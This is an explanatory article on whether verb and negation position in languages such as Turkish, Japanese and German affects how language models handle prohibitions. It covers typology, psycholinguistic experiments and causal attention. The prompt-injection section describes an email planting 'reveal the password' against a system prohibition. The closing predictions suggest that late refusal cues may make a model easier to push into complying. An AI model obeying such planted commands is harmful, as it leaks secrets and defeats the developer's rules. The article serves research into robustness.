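# Does Word Order Affect How Language Models Follow and Override Instructions?

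## Where do languages put the verb, the command and the negation?

Word order typology classifies languages by the usual order of subject, verb, object and other sentence parts. English has subject-verb-object order (SVO), as in *the dog chased the cat*. Japanese has subject-object-verb order (SOV), so the same sentence runs *the dog the cat chased*. In commands, English puts the negation and the verb near the front, as in *do not reveal the password*, while Japanese puts the password first and the verb and its negation at the end.

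Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, receive instructions as ordinary text in whatever language the developer or user writes. Most of them compute the representation of each token (a word or piece of a word) only from that token and earlier ones, a design called causal attention. A model could therefore be less reliable at obeying an instruction, respecting a prohibition, refusing a request or resisting a planted command when the decisive word comes late. No study has isolated word order as the cause of such a difference. The evidence is indirect, and languages with different word orders also differ in many other ways, especially in resource level, the amount of usable training text available.

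### The six basic orders

All six possible orders of subject (S), verb (V) and object (O) occur in the world's languages. *Order of Subject, Object and Verb*, linguist Matthew Dryer's chapter in the online World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), classifies 1,376 languages by their dominant order in statements where both subject and object contain a noun. SOV is the most common, with 564 languages (41%), followed by SVO with 488 (35%). The verb comes first in 95 VSO languages, such as Irish, and in 25 VOS languages. Object-first orders are rare, with 11 OVS languages and four OSV languages. The remaining 189 languages have no dominant order.

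The gap between SOV and SVO is narrower in a larger count. *The paradox of SOV* (Levshina, 2025) cites figures from the linguist Harald Hammarström, who counts 2,275 SOV languages (43.3%) and 2,117 SVO languages (40.3%). But much of the SVO total comes from a few big families. SOV is the most common order in 239 language families, and SVO in only 55.

The mix of word orders in a language model's training data differs from the mix across languages. *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages* (Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins, 2026) points out that the languages with the most text, including English and Chinese, are overwhelmingly SVO. SOV is therefore a minority order in the data, though it is the most common order among languages.

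Verb position also tends to match the order of other phrases in a language. The head of a phrase is the word that governs the rest of it, as a verb governs its object and a preposition governs its noun. Head-final order places the head after its dependents, and head-initial order places it before them. English is head-initial in *from Tokyo*. Japanese is head-final in *Tōkyō kara*, literally "Tokyo from", where the postposition *kara* follows its noun. Dryer, in *Relationship between the Order of Object and Verb*, counts 472 languages that combine object-verb order with postpositions and 456 that combine verb-object order with prepositions. Only 56 languages mix the two patterns, including Persian, which puts the verb after its object but uses prepositions.

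Languages that put the object before the verb also tend to put possessors before nouns, adverbs before verbs, and the word corresponding to *that* in *she knows that he left* at the end of its clause, according to Dryer, in *Order of Object and Verb*. The position of adjectives does not correlate with that of the verb. Arzt and colleagues code each language on five such choices besides the basic order. Japanese is head-final on all five, while English is head-initial on all but the adjective. Linguists still dispute why the choices cluster. One explanation is ease of processing. Another is historical, since many prepositions and postpositions descend from verbs and have kept the verb's old position.

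The clustering makes it harder to compare models across languages, because translating a prompt from English into Japanese moves the verb and also the heads of nearly all other phrases.

### One prohibition in six languages

The table takes a single prohibition through six languages. The negation cue is the word or affix that makes the clause negative.

| Language | Prohibition | Word by word | Main verb | Negation cue |
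|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | do not reveal the password | do / not / reveal / the / password | third of five words | second word, before the verb |
| Mandarin | búyào tòulù mìmǎ | don't / reveal / password | second of three words | first word, before the verb |
| Japanese | pasuwādo o akasanaide kudasai | password / object marker / reveal-not / please | third of four words, after the object | *-nai-*, inside the verb and after its stem |
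| Turkish | şifreyi söyleme | password (object form) / tell-not | last word | *-me*, the last syllable |
| Hindi | pāsvard mat batāo | password / don't / tell | last word | second of three words, before the verb |
| German | verrate das Passwort nicht | reveal / the / password / not | first word | last word |

In English and Mandarin, a reader knows almost at once that the sentence is a prohibition. In Turkish, the reader has to wait for the final syllable, *-me*, because *şifreyi söyle* means "tell the password". Even *söyleme* is ambiguous until the word ends, since *söylemelisin*, "you must tell", begins with the same letters. In Japanese, the difference appears slightly earlier. The prohibition differs from *pasuwādo o akashite kudasai*, "please reveal the password", from the third syllable of the verb onwards.

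These sentences are very short, and the gap widens with length. In "Do not tell anyone outside the company the password that the administrator gave out yesterday", the negation is still the second word. The Turkish version, *yöneticinin dün verdiği şifreyi şirket dışından kimseye söyleme*, has seven words before the verb, which carries the negation. A practised reader gets a hint one word early, because *kimseye* ("to anyone") normally appears with a negation or in a question.

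Hindi is also verb-final, but its negation is a separate word before the verb, so the reader sees the negation before reaching *batāo*, "tell". A negative command in German puts the verb first, earlier than in English, and *nicht* last, after the object. The reader therefore sees *verrate das Passwort*, a complete command to reveal the password, before reaching the *nicht* that cancels it.

Verb position and negation position are therefore separate variables. If models missed prohibitions in Turkish, the late verb, the late negation or both could be the cause. Hindi would help to test the effect of the late verb, and German the effect of the late negation. A study that only sorts languages into SVO and SOV cannot separate these effects.

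### Where negation usually stands

Six languages show only that the combinations exist. The best source for how common they are is another WALS chapter, Dryer's *Position of Negative Morpheme With Respect to Subject, Object, and Verb*, which covers negative statements. Among languages with one negative marker in one fixed position, the chapter's categories add up to 208 SVO languages with the marker before the verb and 103 with it after. The totals for SOV languages are 191 and 176. The negation therefore precedes the verb in two thirds of these SVO languages and in just over half of the SOV ones.

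SOV and SVO languages differ much more in whether the negation follows the object than in whether it follows the verb. This comparison leaves out some languages because the order of negation and object is not documented for them. In 289 of the remaining 310 SOV languages (93%), the negation follows the object, either just before the verb, as in Hindi, or on or after it, as in Turkish. The same is true of 81 of 277 SVO languages (29%), which Dryer finds concentrated in central Africa, around New Guinea and in part of Southeast Asia. A reader of a typical SOV language therefore meets the negation late in the clause, even where it precedes the verb. Whether a language model is affected by the negation coming late or by its coming after the verb is an empirical question.

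Negation varies in form as well as position. Dryer reports that 57% of SOV languages express negation with an affix, a piece attached to the verb, against 29% of SVO languages. Among these affixes, those in SOV languages are mostly suffixes (128 languages, against 49 with prefixes), while those in SVO languages are mostly prefixes (67, against 12 with suffixes). The Turkish suffix *-me* is typical of SOV languages. A comparison between English *not* and Turkish *-me* therefore involves differences in both position and form, since *not* is a separate word that comes early and *-me* is a suffix that comes late.

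These figures all describe statements. Negative commands, which linguists call prohibitives, might behave differently. The Danish linguist Otto Jespersen argued in 1917 that speakers like to put the negation early, especially in prohibitions, where the hearer should realise as soon as possible that the speaker is not giving permission. Laurence Horn later raised a worry very close to the one about language models, that a hearer who gets *kill him* before the negation may already have acted.

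Van Olmen (2021), in *On order and prohibition*, tested whether negation comes earlier in prohibitions than in statements, using 179 languages chosen to balance families and regions. He classified each language by whether its negation always, optionally or never comes before the verb, once for statements and once for prohibitions. He did this separately for the finite verb, which carries the grammatical marking, and the main verb, because negation can fall between them. In *do not reveal*, for example, it follows the finite verb *do* and precedes the main verb *reveal*. He found no evidence that negation comes earlier in prohibitions, and rejected the hypothesis. The reason can be seen in his earlier count on nearly the same sample, where 96 languages put the negation before the verb in both sentence types, 11 only in prohibitions and 12 only in statements.

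The general figures for statements are therefore a reasonable guide to prohibitions, though individual languages differ. Khalkha Mongolian attaches a negative suffix to the verb in statements but begins a prohibition with a separate word, as in *bitegii jav*, "don't go". Languages evidently have not had to move the negation forward in prohibitions, however urgent it may be for human hearers to catch one early.

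The negative word itself often changes in prohibitions. In the atlas's chapter on the subject, Van der Auwera, Lejeune and Goussev compare prohibitions addressed to one person in 496 languages. Of these, 113, including English and Turkish, combine the ordinary command form with the ordinary negation. Spanish and 54 others keep the ordinary negation but change the verb form, as in *no cantes*, "don't sing", beside *canta*, "sing". The other 328, about two thirds, use a negation that does not occur in ordinary statements.

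Mandarin is one of these. In separate work, van der Auwera calls *bié* and *búyào* "prohibitive markers" for this reason. Hindi *mat* works in much the same way, while statements normally take *nahī̃*. Japanese has both options. The polite request in the table uses the everyday negative *-nai*, and the blunt *akasu na*, "don't reveal", uses a particle reserved for prohibitions. A dedicated prohibitive marks both the command and the negation, whereas English *not* marks only the negation. This could make a prohibition easier to recognise wherever the marker stands, so comparisons between languages must also account for it.

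### What a single label leaves out

The labels "SOV" and "SVO" summarize a language's word order, but neither fits German. Dryer lists German as having no dominant order because the position of the main verb depends on the type of clause. The verb precedes the object in *Anna trinkt Wasser*, "Anna is drinking water". With an auxiliary, the main verb moves to the end, as in *Anna hat Wasser getrunken*, "Anna has drunk water". In a subordinate clause, the whole verb moves to the end, as in *dass Anna Wasser trinkt*, "that Anna is drinking water".

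A German developer can therefore word a prohibition in different ways. *Verrate das Passwort nicht* has the verb first and the negation last. *Du darfst das Passwort nicht verraten*, "you may not reveal the password", has the negation just before a final verb, much as in Hindi. So does the impersonal *das Passwort nicht verraten*, which follows the pattern of the warning *nicht hinauslehnen*, "don't lean out". Because the three have nearly the same vocabulary and the same practical meaning, comparing them is an attractive way to test the effect of word order within one language.

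Turkish is labelled SOV, but its word order is flexible. Because the ending *-yi* marks *şifre* ("password") as the object, a speaker can also say *söyleme şifreyi*, with the verb and its negation first. Atlas labels do not distinguish flexible languages from rigid ones. Dryer classifies a flexible language by its dominant order if it has one, so Russian counts as SVO. Arzt and colleagues add that the databases rely mostly on descriptions in grammars rather than counts from written text, so a label may not closely match the word order in a given body of text.

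Experts applying these categories do not always agree either. Hammarström (2015), in *Basic Word Order Typology*, compared several databases and found that WALS and another large collection gave the same label to 1,117 of 1,292 languages, or 86.5%. In the most common disagreement, WALS listed a language as having no dominant order and the other collection listed it as SOV.

Labels such as SOV fit commands poorly because they describe statements with both a subject and an object, and a command usually has no expressed subject. Even in ordinary text, many clauses lack the full pattern. Levshina counted main clauses in 150 annotated text collections covering 77 languages. Verb-final clauses with both subject and object expressed as nouns or pronouns never made up more than 30% of the total, even in languages that grammarians call SOV. The maximum rose to 40% when she also counted whole clauses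 as subjects or objects.

In some languages, commands can depart from the usual word order. Savi, spoken in Afghanistan, and Iraqw, spoken in Tanzania, normally require the object before the verb, but Dryer notes that both allow the verb to come first in commands. Van Olmen cites a wider tendency in this direction, which the linguist Alexandra Aikhenvald attributes to the purpose of a command, because the speaker wants an action and the verb names it. Researchers therefore can't safely infer the word order of a system's instructions from the language they are written in, and have to check the sentences in the prompt.

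### Commands inside a chat prompt

A prompt is the text that a language model receives before it writes a reply. In a chat application, it normally has several parts. The system message comes from the developer and sets rules, such as not revealing a password. The user message comes from the person typing. Tool output is text that a program returns when the model calls it, such as a web page, a file or the contents of an inbox. Special markers show where each part begins, but the model processes all of them as one sequence of tokens.

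These parts can contain conflicting commands, and developers train models to settle the conflict by source. The instruction hierarchy is the rule that system instructions outrank user instructions, which outrank text returned by tools. If the system message forbids revealing the password and the user asks for it, the model should follow the system message. The rule ranks commands only by source, whatever their language or word order, but a model can apply it only if it correctly recognises which sentences are commands and which of those are negative.

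Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing text in a lower-ranked source to make the model disobey a higher-ranked instruction. For example, an attacker might send an email containing *reveal the password*, which an assistant then reads while summarising the inbox. In English, the developer's prohibition, *do not reveal the password*, differs from the attacker's command at the first word, whereas the Turkish command *şifreyi söyle* and prohibition *şifreyi söyleme* are identical until the last syllable.

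Researchers measure compliance, the share of responses that satisfy the instruction the model was meant to follow. An assistant that obeys the attacker's instructions in the email has therefore failed to comply. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request, and it may be right or wrong. Refusing to give the user the password complies with the system message, but refusing to summarise a harmless email does not.

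Languages also differ in where they put the refusal cue, the words that show the model is declining. In *I cannot tell you the password*, the cue is the second word, *cannot*. In the Japanese equivalent, *pasuwādo o oshieru koto wa dekimasen*, it is the last word, *dekimasen* ("cannot").

"Late" can also refer to either clause position, which is where a word stands within its sentence, or prompt position, which is where a whole instruction stands within the prompt. A Turkish prohibition in the first line of a system message has its negation at the end of the clause but near the beginning of the prompt. An English prohibition in the prompt's last line has its negation early in the clause but near the end of the prompt.

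## What do people do while they wait for a late verb?

Speakers of Turkish, Japanese and Hindi regularly wait for late verbs without apparent trouble. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have tried to find out how, mostly by timing readers word by word and tracking their eye movements. The results bear on whether a late verb is a handicap and what a reader would need to cope with one.

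### Guessing before the verb arrives

Kamide, Altmann and Haywood (2003) found in *The time-course of prediction in incremental sentence processing* that Japanese listeners start making sense of the nouns before the verb comes. In their experiment, 22 native speakers saw a picture containing, for example, a waitress, a customer, a hamburger and a dustbin, and heard a sentence about it. One version began *weitoresu-ga kyaku-ni tanosigeni*, "waitress (subject) customer (to) merrily", and continued with the waitress bringing a hamburger. The other began *weitoresu-ga kyaku-o tanosigeni*, where *-o* marks the customer as the object, and ended with the waitress teasing the customer. Up to the end of the adverb, the two versions differ only in the particle after "customer".

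The researchers counted eye movements to the hamburger from the start of the adverb until the next word, which took a little under a second. Listeners looked at it in 38.1% of trials after *-ni* and in 23.9% after *-o*. They had heard neither "hamburger" nor the verb. The particle *-ni* was enough to suggest that something would pass to the customer, and the hamburger was the only plausible thing in the picture. (The experiment doesn't show whether listeners also took the waitress into account, since "to the customer" might be enough by itself.)

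Case particles can also indicate the form of the coming verb. In an eye-tracking study by Mitsugi, native Japanese speakers used them to predict whether the verb would be active or passive. People who had learned Japanese as a second language did not. Knowing the particles is therefore not enough, and people seem to need a lot of practice before they can use them to predict the verb.

People who guess before the verb arrives can guess wrong. In *One word at a time*, Sato, Schafer and Bergen chose Japanese because a final verb can change what the reader should be picturing, as "crack" changes a whole egg to a broken one. They found that people form a detailed picture of an object's shape before the verb, and that this picture can change when the verb contradicts it.

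### Two theories of what the wait costs

The two main theories differ on whether the words before the verb burden the reader's memory or give the reader clues.

The memory theory comes from the psycholinguist Edward Gibson. His *Linguistic complexity* (1998) distinguished two sources of difficulty. The first is remembering what the sentence still needs, such as a verb that has not yet come. The second is connecting a new word to the earlier words it belongs with, which gets harder as the distance between them grows. The later version of the theory, dependency locality, measures that distance by counting the new people, things or events introduced in between. It predicts that reading times rise steadily with the count (Bartek et al., 2011).

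In *pasuwādo o akasanaide kudasai*, "please do not reveal the password", nothing comes between the password and the verb. In *pasuwādo o kyaku ni akasanaide kudasai*, "please do not reveal the password to customers", *kyaku ni* ("to customers") comes between them, so the theory predicts that the verb will take longer to read. It predicts difficulty when a lot of material comes before the verb, not that verb-final languages are hard in general.

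Some of the support comes from English. Grodner and Gibson (2005) ran two studies in which people read sentences at their own pace, and concluded that the difficulty of fitting in a new word depended largely on how much material separated it from the earlier words it connects to. Gibson (2025) also uses the principle to explain why languages tend to put heads consistently first or consistently last, which keeps related words close together.

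The rival theory starts from prediction. Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, argued that a word is hard to read to the extent that it is unexpected, developing a proposal that John Hale had made in 2001. The measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | earlier words)

A word that is certain to come next has a surprisal of 0 bits. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds 1 bit.

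In the German sentence *er hat den Abgeordneten begleitet*, literally "he has the delegate escorted", suppose a reader who has reached *den Abgeordneten* expects the verb next with probability 1/4 and, if it does come next, expects *begleitet* with probability 1/8. With these invented numbers, the probability of *begleitet* is 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, and its surprisal is 5 bits. If *ans Rednerpult*, "to the lectern", is added before the verb, fewer other phrases are likely to follow, so the chance that the verb comes next might rise to 1/2. Fewer verbs fit as well, since one can escort a delegate to a lectern but hardly praise one to it, so the chance that the verb is *begleitet* might rise to 1/4. The probability is then 1/8 and the surprisal 3 bits. The extra phrase makes the verb easier, with one bit of the reduction coming from a better idea of when the verb will come and the other from a better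 idea of which verb it will be.

In Levy's account, surprisal measures effort because it measures how much a reader has to update their interpretation of the sentence. The reader considers many possible analyses at once, each with a probability. A new word eliminates the analyses that don't fit it, and the probabilities of the rest go up. In the first sentence, the analyses compatible with *begleitet* held 1/32 of the total probability, so each becomes 32 times as probable when the word arrives. The base-2 logarithm of 32 is 5, the same as the surprisal. Levy proved that this holds in general: a word's surprisal equals the relative entropy between the reader's probabilities before and after it, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Readers therefore don't have to calculate predictions separately, because they already produce them by keeping their interpretation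 up to date.

### Longer waits, faster verbs

The German example comes from an experiment that Lars Konieczny published in 2000 and Levy reanalysed. Konieczny varied what came between the object and the final verb, and timed how long readers spent on the verb. Dependency locality predicts that readers slow down at the verb as more words separate it from its object, while surprisal predicts that they speed up.

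| Sentence | Between object and verb | Surprisal of the verb | Average reading time at the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Er hat den Abgeordneten begleitet* | nothing | 15.99 bits | 514 ms |
| *Er hat den Abgeordneten ans Rednerpult begleitet* | "to the lectern" | 15.41 bits | 477 ms |
| *Er hat den Abgeordneten an das große Rednerpult begleitet* | "to the large lectern" | 15.35 bits | 463 ms |

People read the verb faster. The reading times are averages over all of Konieczny's sentences, while the surprisals are Levy's estimates for this one sentence, from a grammar with probabilities taken from a collection of analysed German text. In that grammar, the short phrase makes the verb about one and a half times as likely. The grammar tracks types of phrase rather than particular verbs, so it predicts when a verb will come but not which verb it will be. Konieczny had favoured the second explanation,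 that the extra phrase narrows down which verb is coming, but the data fit both explanations.

I put less weight on the difference between the short and the long phrase. The reading times differ by only 14 ms, and when Levy checked other sentences from the experiment, the model got that comparison right in only half of them.

A 2003 follow-up by Konieczny and Döring is cleaner because the two versions differ by a single letter. In *der Freund dem Kunden das Auto verkaufte*, the friend sold the car to the client. In *der Freund des Kunden das Auto verkaufte*, the friend of the client sold the car. (In the experiment, the clauses followed *die Einsicht, dass*, "the insight that", and the car was described as plastic.) Readers took 555 ms to get past the verb with *dem* and 793 ms with *des*, counting any looks back at earlier words. Dependency locality predicts slower reading with *dem*, because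 the client is one more thing to connect to the verb. Levy's model again predicts the right direction.

Shravan Vasishth and Richard Lewis found in 2006 that Hindi readers can also speed up at a verb when more material comes before it. Jaeger and colleagues later reported speedups even in English, when phrases were inserted between a verb and a noun it belongs with. Their result is hard to reconcile with Grodner and Gibson's conclusion.

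Both effects may well be real. Levy grants that the words before a verb add to the load on memory as well as sharpening expectations, and which effect is stronger presumably depends on how informative those words are. But the German and Hindi results suggest that, in ordinary sentences, a longer wait for the verb doesn't have to make it harder to process and can make it easier.

### A verb that English readers forget

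The memory theory does better with sentences that stack one clause inside another. Vasishth, Suckow and colleagues (2010), in *Short-term forgetting in sentence comprehension*, used sentences like this one:

*The carpenter who the craftsman that the peasant carried hurt supervised the apprentice.*

"The carpenter who the craftsman that the peasant carried hurt supervised the apprentice" is grammatical but nearly unreadable. It means that the peasant carried the craftsman, the craftsman hurt the carpenter, and the carpenter supervised the apprentice. Leaving out *hurt* makes the sentence ungrammatical, because *the craftsman* no longer has a verb. Yet English speakers in earlier studies rated sentences with the middle verb missing as no worse than the complete ones, or even as better. French speakers also preferred the ungrammatical version.

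Gibson and his colleague James Thomas had explained this in 1999 as forgetting. By the time readers reach the third noun, they are waiting for three verbs. Expecting the main verb takes no memory. Expecting each of the others takes more memory the more new people or things have come up since the reader began to expect it, so the middle verb takes the most. When the total gets too high, readers stop expecting the middle verb and don't notice that it is missing.

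Vasishth and colleagues tested this with seven reading experiments, five in English and two in German. When the middle verb was missing, English readers were faster at the final verb, just after it, or both, as the forgetting theory predicts. German readers were slower, apparently because they still expected the middle verb.

The obvious difference is that German subordinate clauses put the verb last, so German readers have a lifetime of practice in waiting for it. German also requires commas around these clauses, which might help readers keep track of them. Two of the English experiments tested this by adding commas, and English readers still found the defective sentences easier. This doesn't quite rule out commas as an explanation, because German readers are used to relying on them and English readers are not. Whatever the cause, the difference between German and English readers counts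 against a fixed memory limit that is the same in every language. Vasishth and colleagues also point to a simple neural network model that reproduces both patterns.

It is still unclear whether German readers hold on to an expected verb better than English readers do. If they do, a delay should help them more. But Jaeger and colleagues found speedups in English, which suggests that the two languages are more alike than we would then expect.

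### When the negation comes last

Case markers help a reader predict a late verb, but not whether it will be negative. In Turkish, the reader learns this only from the final *-me*.

Researchers disagree about how people understand negation, wherever it appears in a sentence. On the two-step account, a reader of *the window is not open* first imagines an open window and then rejects it, while on the one-step account, the reader imagines a closed window from the start. If the two-step account is right, the difference between Turkish and English may be smaller than it looks, since English readers would still imagine the affirmative first, even after seeing *not*.

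Some brain recordings suggest this. *Dogs Cannot Bark* describes an experiment by Fischler and colleagues that used sentences such as *a robin is not a tree* and *a robin is not a bird*. The researchers measured the N400, a brain response that is stronger for words that don't fit the meaning so far. It was stronger for *tree* than for *bird*, although the sentence with *tree* is the true one. The response seemed to depend on the association between robins and birds, regardless of the word *not*. In *Event-related potential correlates of negation in a sentence-picture verification paradigm*, Lüdtke and colleagues (2008) showed people a sentence such as *in front of the tower there is no ghost*, followed by a picture either 250 or 1,500 ms later. The word *no* immediately affected the brain's response to *ghost*, but the responses to the picture showed that readers fully included the negation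 in the sentence's meaning only later.

This delay does not always occur. *Brain responses to negated and affirmative meanings in the auditory modality* (2023) cites work in which negative sentences that made sense in context produced much the same N400 pattern as affirmative ones. Part of the difficulty may be that "a robin is not a tree" is an odd thing to say without context.

The best direct comparison of early and late negation uses Mongolian, which puts "not" at the end, and Mandarin, which puts it before the predicate. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Post-verbal Effect of Negators in Mongolian Contradictory Negations*, tested 49 students who spoke both languages. Each student read a sentence such as "the window is open not", pressed a key, and 250 ms later judged whether a picture matched it. If late negation makes people picture the affirmative first, an open window should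 have been easier to judge at that point in Mongolian. But the students were already picturing the window as closed in both languages. Late negation still added some measurable difficulty at 250 ms.

However, the clock started only when the student pressed the key after reading the whole sentence. By then, the student could have imagined an open window, reached the "not" and corrected the picture. The sentences were also the easiest kind, because a window that is not open must be closed. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two-step account better fit sentences such as *the skirt is not red*, which leave many possibilities. Many prohibitions are more like the skirt example, such as "Do not reveal the password", which rules out one action without specifying what to do instead.

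A Japanese study, *Comparisons between processing linguistic and mathematical negations* (Kinjo and Saito, 2025), supports the two-step account. It compared how people judged statements about shapes, such as "● is not ▲", which in Japanese end with the negation *-nai*, and equations such as ● ≠ ▲, where the negation is in the middle. The two experiments had 19 and 21 participants, who each completed ten sessions.

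Negative statements took longer in both formats. When the two shapes were the same, people in the first experiment took 993 ms on average for negatives and 734 ms for affirmatives. When the shapes differed, the times were 1,061 and 955 ms. Practice narrowed the gap but did not close it. Negatives were also faster when the shapes matched, which fits the two-step account. Someone who first checks the affirmative version and then reverses the answer should be quick to reject "● is not ●", because "● is ●" is easy to check, and slower to accept "● is not ▲".

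Sentences and equations showed the same pattern, which is the most useful result for this question. If the final *-nai* caused the extra work, the penalty for negation should have been larger in sentences than in equations, and it wasn't. The comparison is rough, since an equation differs from a sentence in far more than the position of the negation.

Readers sometimes seem to take a clause as affirmative first and then revise, and this happens with early negation as well as late. When the negation comes late, they may not have committed to the affirmative reading before they reach it. Levy's theory suggests that the affirmative and negative readings are both available, and that the final syllable shifts the weight from one to the other.

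### Words that announce a negation

If that is right, how hard a late negation is to process depends on how likely it seemed beforehand, and a speaker can make it seem more likely by signalling it early. Japanese *kesshite*, "by no means", normally requires a negation later in the clause. In *kesshite pasuwādo o akasanaide kudasai*, "please do not under any circumstances reveal the password", the first word signals the negation, though the positions of the verb and *-nai* are unchanged. Korean *gyeolko* works in the same way. Turkish has *sakın*, a warning that typically introduces a prohibition, as in *sakın şifreyi söyleme*. Pitch can also help in speech. Japanese *darenimo* means "to everyone" with one pitch pattern and requires a negation with another.

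Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in eight requests about a password is negative, so the negation has a surprisal of 3 bits. After *kesshite*, the negation might have a probability of 31/32 and a surprisal of about 0.05 bits, while an affirmative ending would have a surprisal of 5 bits. But dependency locality predicts at least some added difficulty, because the reader now has to keep the expected negation in memory until the end of the clause. I expect the adverb to help on balance, because Japanese listeners readily use case particles, but the particle experiments don't test that.

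When a long Japanese prohibition opens with *kesshite*, the reader can tell early that it is a prohibition, much as an English reader can from an early *not*. Opening with *zettai ni*, "absolutely", makes a command more forceful but doesn't reveal which kind it is, because the phrase goes with both "do" and "don't".

### Effort and obedience

These experiments measured where people looked, how long they spent on a word, how their brains responded, or how quickly they judged a sentence or a picture. None gave people a command and checked whether they obeyed it. A reader who spends an extra 100 ms on a negation may still obey every prohibition, so we can't infer compliance from these measures of time, attention and effort.

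Reading times don't always predict how well people answer questions about what they read. In the German self-paced reading experiment by Vasishth and colleagues, people read the complete sentences faster than the defective ones, but answered questions about them slightly less accurately (65% correct against 71.5%). The researchers warn against drawing much from this difference, because they wrote the questions to keep people attentive and the complete sentences had an extra verb to ask about.

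The closest thing to a behavioural test is a Dutch study by Francesco Foroni and Gün Semin, which Xu and colleagues describe. Foroni and Semin recorded a muscle used for smiling while people took in sentences equivalent to "I am smiling" and "I am smiling not", with the negation after the verb. The negative version inhibited the muscle within the first 200 ms, but the sentences were descriptions, and nobody had told the participants to smile or not to.

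## Why might the position of the verb matter to a language model?

People cope with a late verb by guessing ahead and correcting the guess when the verb arrives. A language model can draw on earlier words at every later step, but it never revises what it computed for them. Whether this makes a late verb harder to handle depends on how the model combines words.

### How causal attention works

Most chat models are decoder-only transformers. Such a model turns each token into a list of numbers, its representation, and updates that list through a stack of layers. Each layer includes an attention step, which mixes information from other tokens into the representation. Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, write the step like this, with M for the mask:

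attention = softmax((QKᵀ + M) / √d) V

Q, K and V each have one row per token, and a token's rows are called its query, key and value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query, keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, which the model uses to average the values.

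The mask M makes the attention causal. It adds 0 to the score of the current token and every earlier one, and −∞ to the score of every later one. Softmax turns −∞ into a weight of exactly 0.

As an invented example, suppose that the word *reveal* in *do not reveal the password* has scores of 0, 2, 1, 0 and 3 for the five words. Without the mask, *password*, the most relevant word, would get 62% of the weight. With the mask, *the* and *password* get nothing because they come after *reveal*, and the weight goes to *do* (9%), *not* (67%) and *reveal* itself (24%). Every layer applies the same mask, so adding layers doesn't let *reveal* draw on the later words.

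### The password example, token by token

The table shows the same prohibition in English and Japanese. It splits the words by meaning, but real models often split them elsewhere.

| Step | English token | What the model can combine so far | Japanese token | What the model can combine so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | do | the start of a command or question | pasuwādo | a password |
| 2 | not | a negation, with the action unknown | o | a password as the object of some verb |
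| 3 | reveal | a ban on revealing something | akasa- | revealing the password, perhaps negative |
| 4 | the | the same, with a noun to come | -nai- | not revealing the password |
| 5 | password | a ban on revealing the password | -de | the same, probably as a request |
| 6 | | | kudasai | a polite request not to reveal the password |

In English, the model encodes *password* after *do not reveal*, so the representation of *password* can include the fact that the password is secret. In Japanese, the model encodes *pasuwādo* before it processes the verb and its negation. The representation of *pasuwādo* is therefore identical in every layer for the Japanese equivalents of "please reveal the password" and "please do not reveal the password". *Read Before You Think*, a 2025 paper on prompting, calls such cases "backward dependencies", meaning that understanding an early part of a question requires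 something that comes later.

English has the same problem with the object, which comes after the verb. The model's representations of *do*, *not* and *reveal* are identical whether the sentence goes on to mention the password or the weather forecast. In both languages, the model can form the complete prohibition only at the last word, which is the noun in English and the verb in Japanese. It can then use the prohibition when processing any later token.

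The verb's position could matter when a user later asks for the password. As the model processes the word *password* in the question, it can attend to the earlier mention of the word. In English, the model's representation of that mention may already include the prohibition, because the verb comes before the noun. In Japanese, the verb comes after the noun, so the model has to get the prohibition from the verb and connect it to the noun. A model with dozens of layers may handle this extra step easily.

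### Reading the whole prompt before replying

Listeners start responding to a sentence before it ends, like the Japanese listeners who looked at the hamburger before they heard the verb. A chat model, by contrast, processes the entire prompt before it writes the first token of its reply. Even if the Turkish *-me* is the last syllable of a prohibition, the model has processed it before it can start obeying the affirmative command.

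The model can also reread the instruction while it writes. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model that handles both images and text was told to list letters from right to left. After the model had written one letter, the researchers took its attention heads, the units that carry out attention, and blocked them one at a time from reading the instruction. They found that a small set of the 1,152 heads read the requested order directly from the instruction. Blocking random heads in the same layers changed the order in at most 1.6% of cases.

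Unlike a listener, who can revise an early guess, the model can't revise an early representation. Because its training consists largely of predicting the next token, its representation of *pasuwādo o* may well contain predictions about the coming verb, such as "enter" or "change". If the verb turns out to be "reveal", those predictions remain in the representation, and later tokens have to outweigh them.

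### Three predictions

If causal attention makes verb position matter, the model's representations of words that come before a command should be less useful for obeying it. Models should then make more mistakes about what a prohibition covers when the verb comes last. Repeating the prompt should reduce these mistakes, because the model can attend to the whole first copy while processing each word of the second. The prediction would be in doubt if repetition helped early-verb and late-verb wordings equally, or if the Turkish wordings *şifreyi söyleme* and *söyleme şifreyi* (both "don't say the password") produced the same compliance across many prompts.

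Distance from the start of the reply gives a different prediction. Many models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) states formally that position then affects the attention score only through the distance between the two tokens. The formula doesn't require nearby tokens to get more weight, but a trained model may give them more. If so, a verb-final command has a small advantage, since its verb and often its negation are closer to the reply. If compliance stays the same when researchers add neutral text between the command and the reply, that would be evidence against this explanation.

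A model may also be easier to push towards compliance if the refusal cue comes late in its reply. A model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the text from which it computes the next. An English reply that begins *I cannot* has largely committed the model to refusing. A Japanese reply that begins *pasuwādo o oshieru koto wa*, "as for telling you the password", can still end in either *dekimasu*, "I can", or *dekimasen*, "I cannot". If researchers made a model state its refusal at the start of a Japanese reply and it refused no more reliably than before, that would count against this idea.

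These effects can offset each other. Weak encoding would reduce compliance in verb-final languages, while the shorter distance between the verb and the reply would increase it. Word order could therefore have an effect even if models complied equally often in English and Japanese.

### Giving the model a second copy

Researchers have extensively tested whether a second copy helps, but not with early and late verbs. *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) proposed repeating the question in reasoning problems so that the model could use later words when encoding earlier ones.

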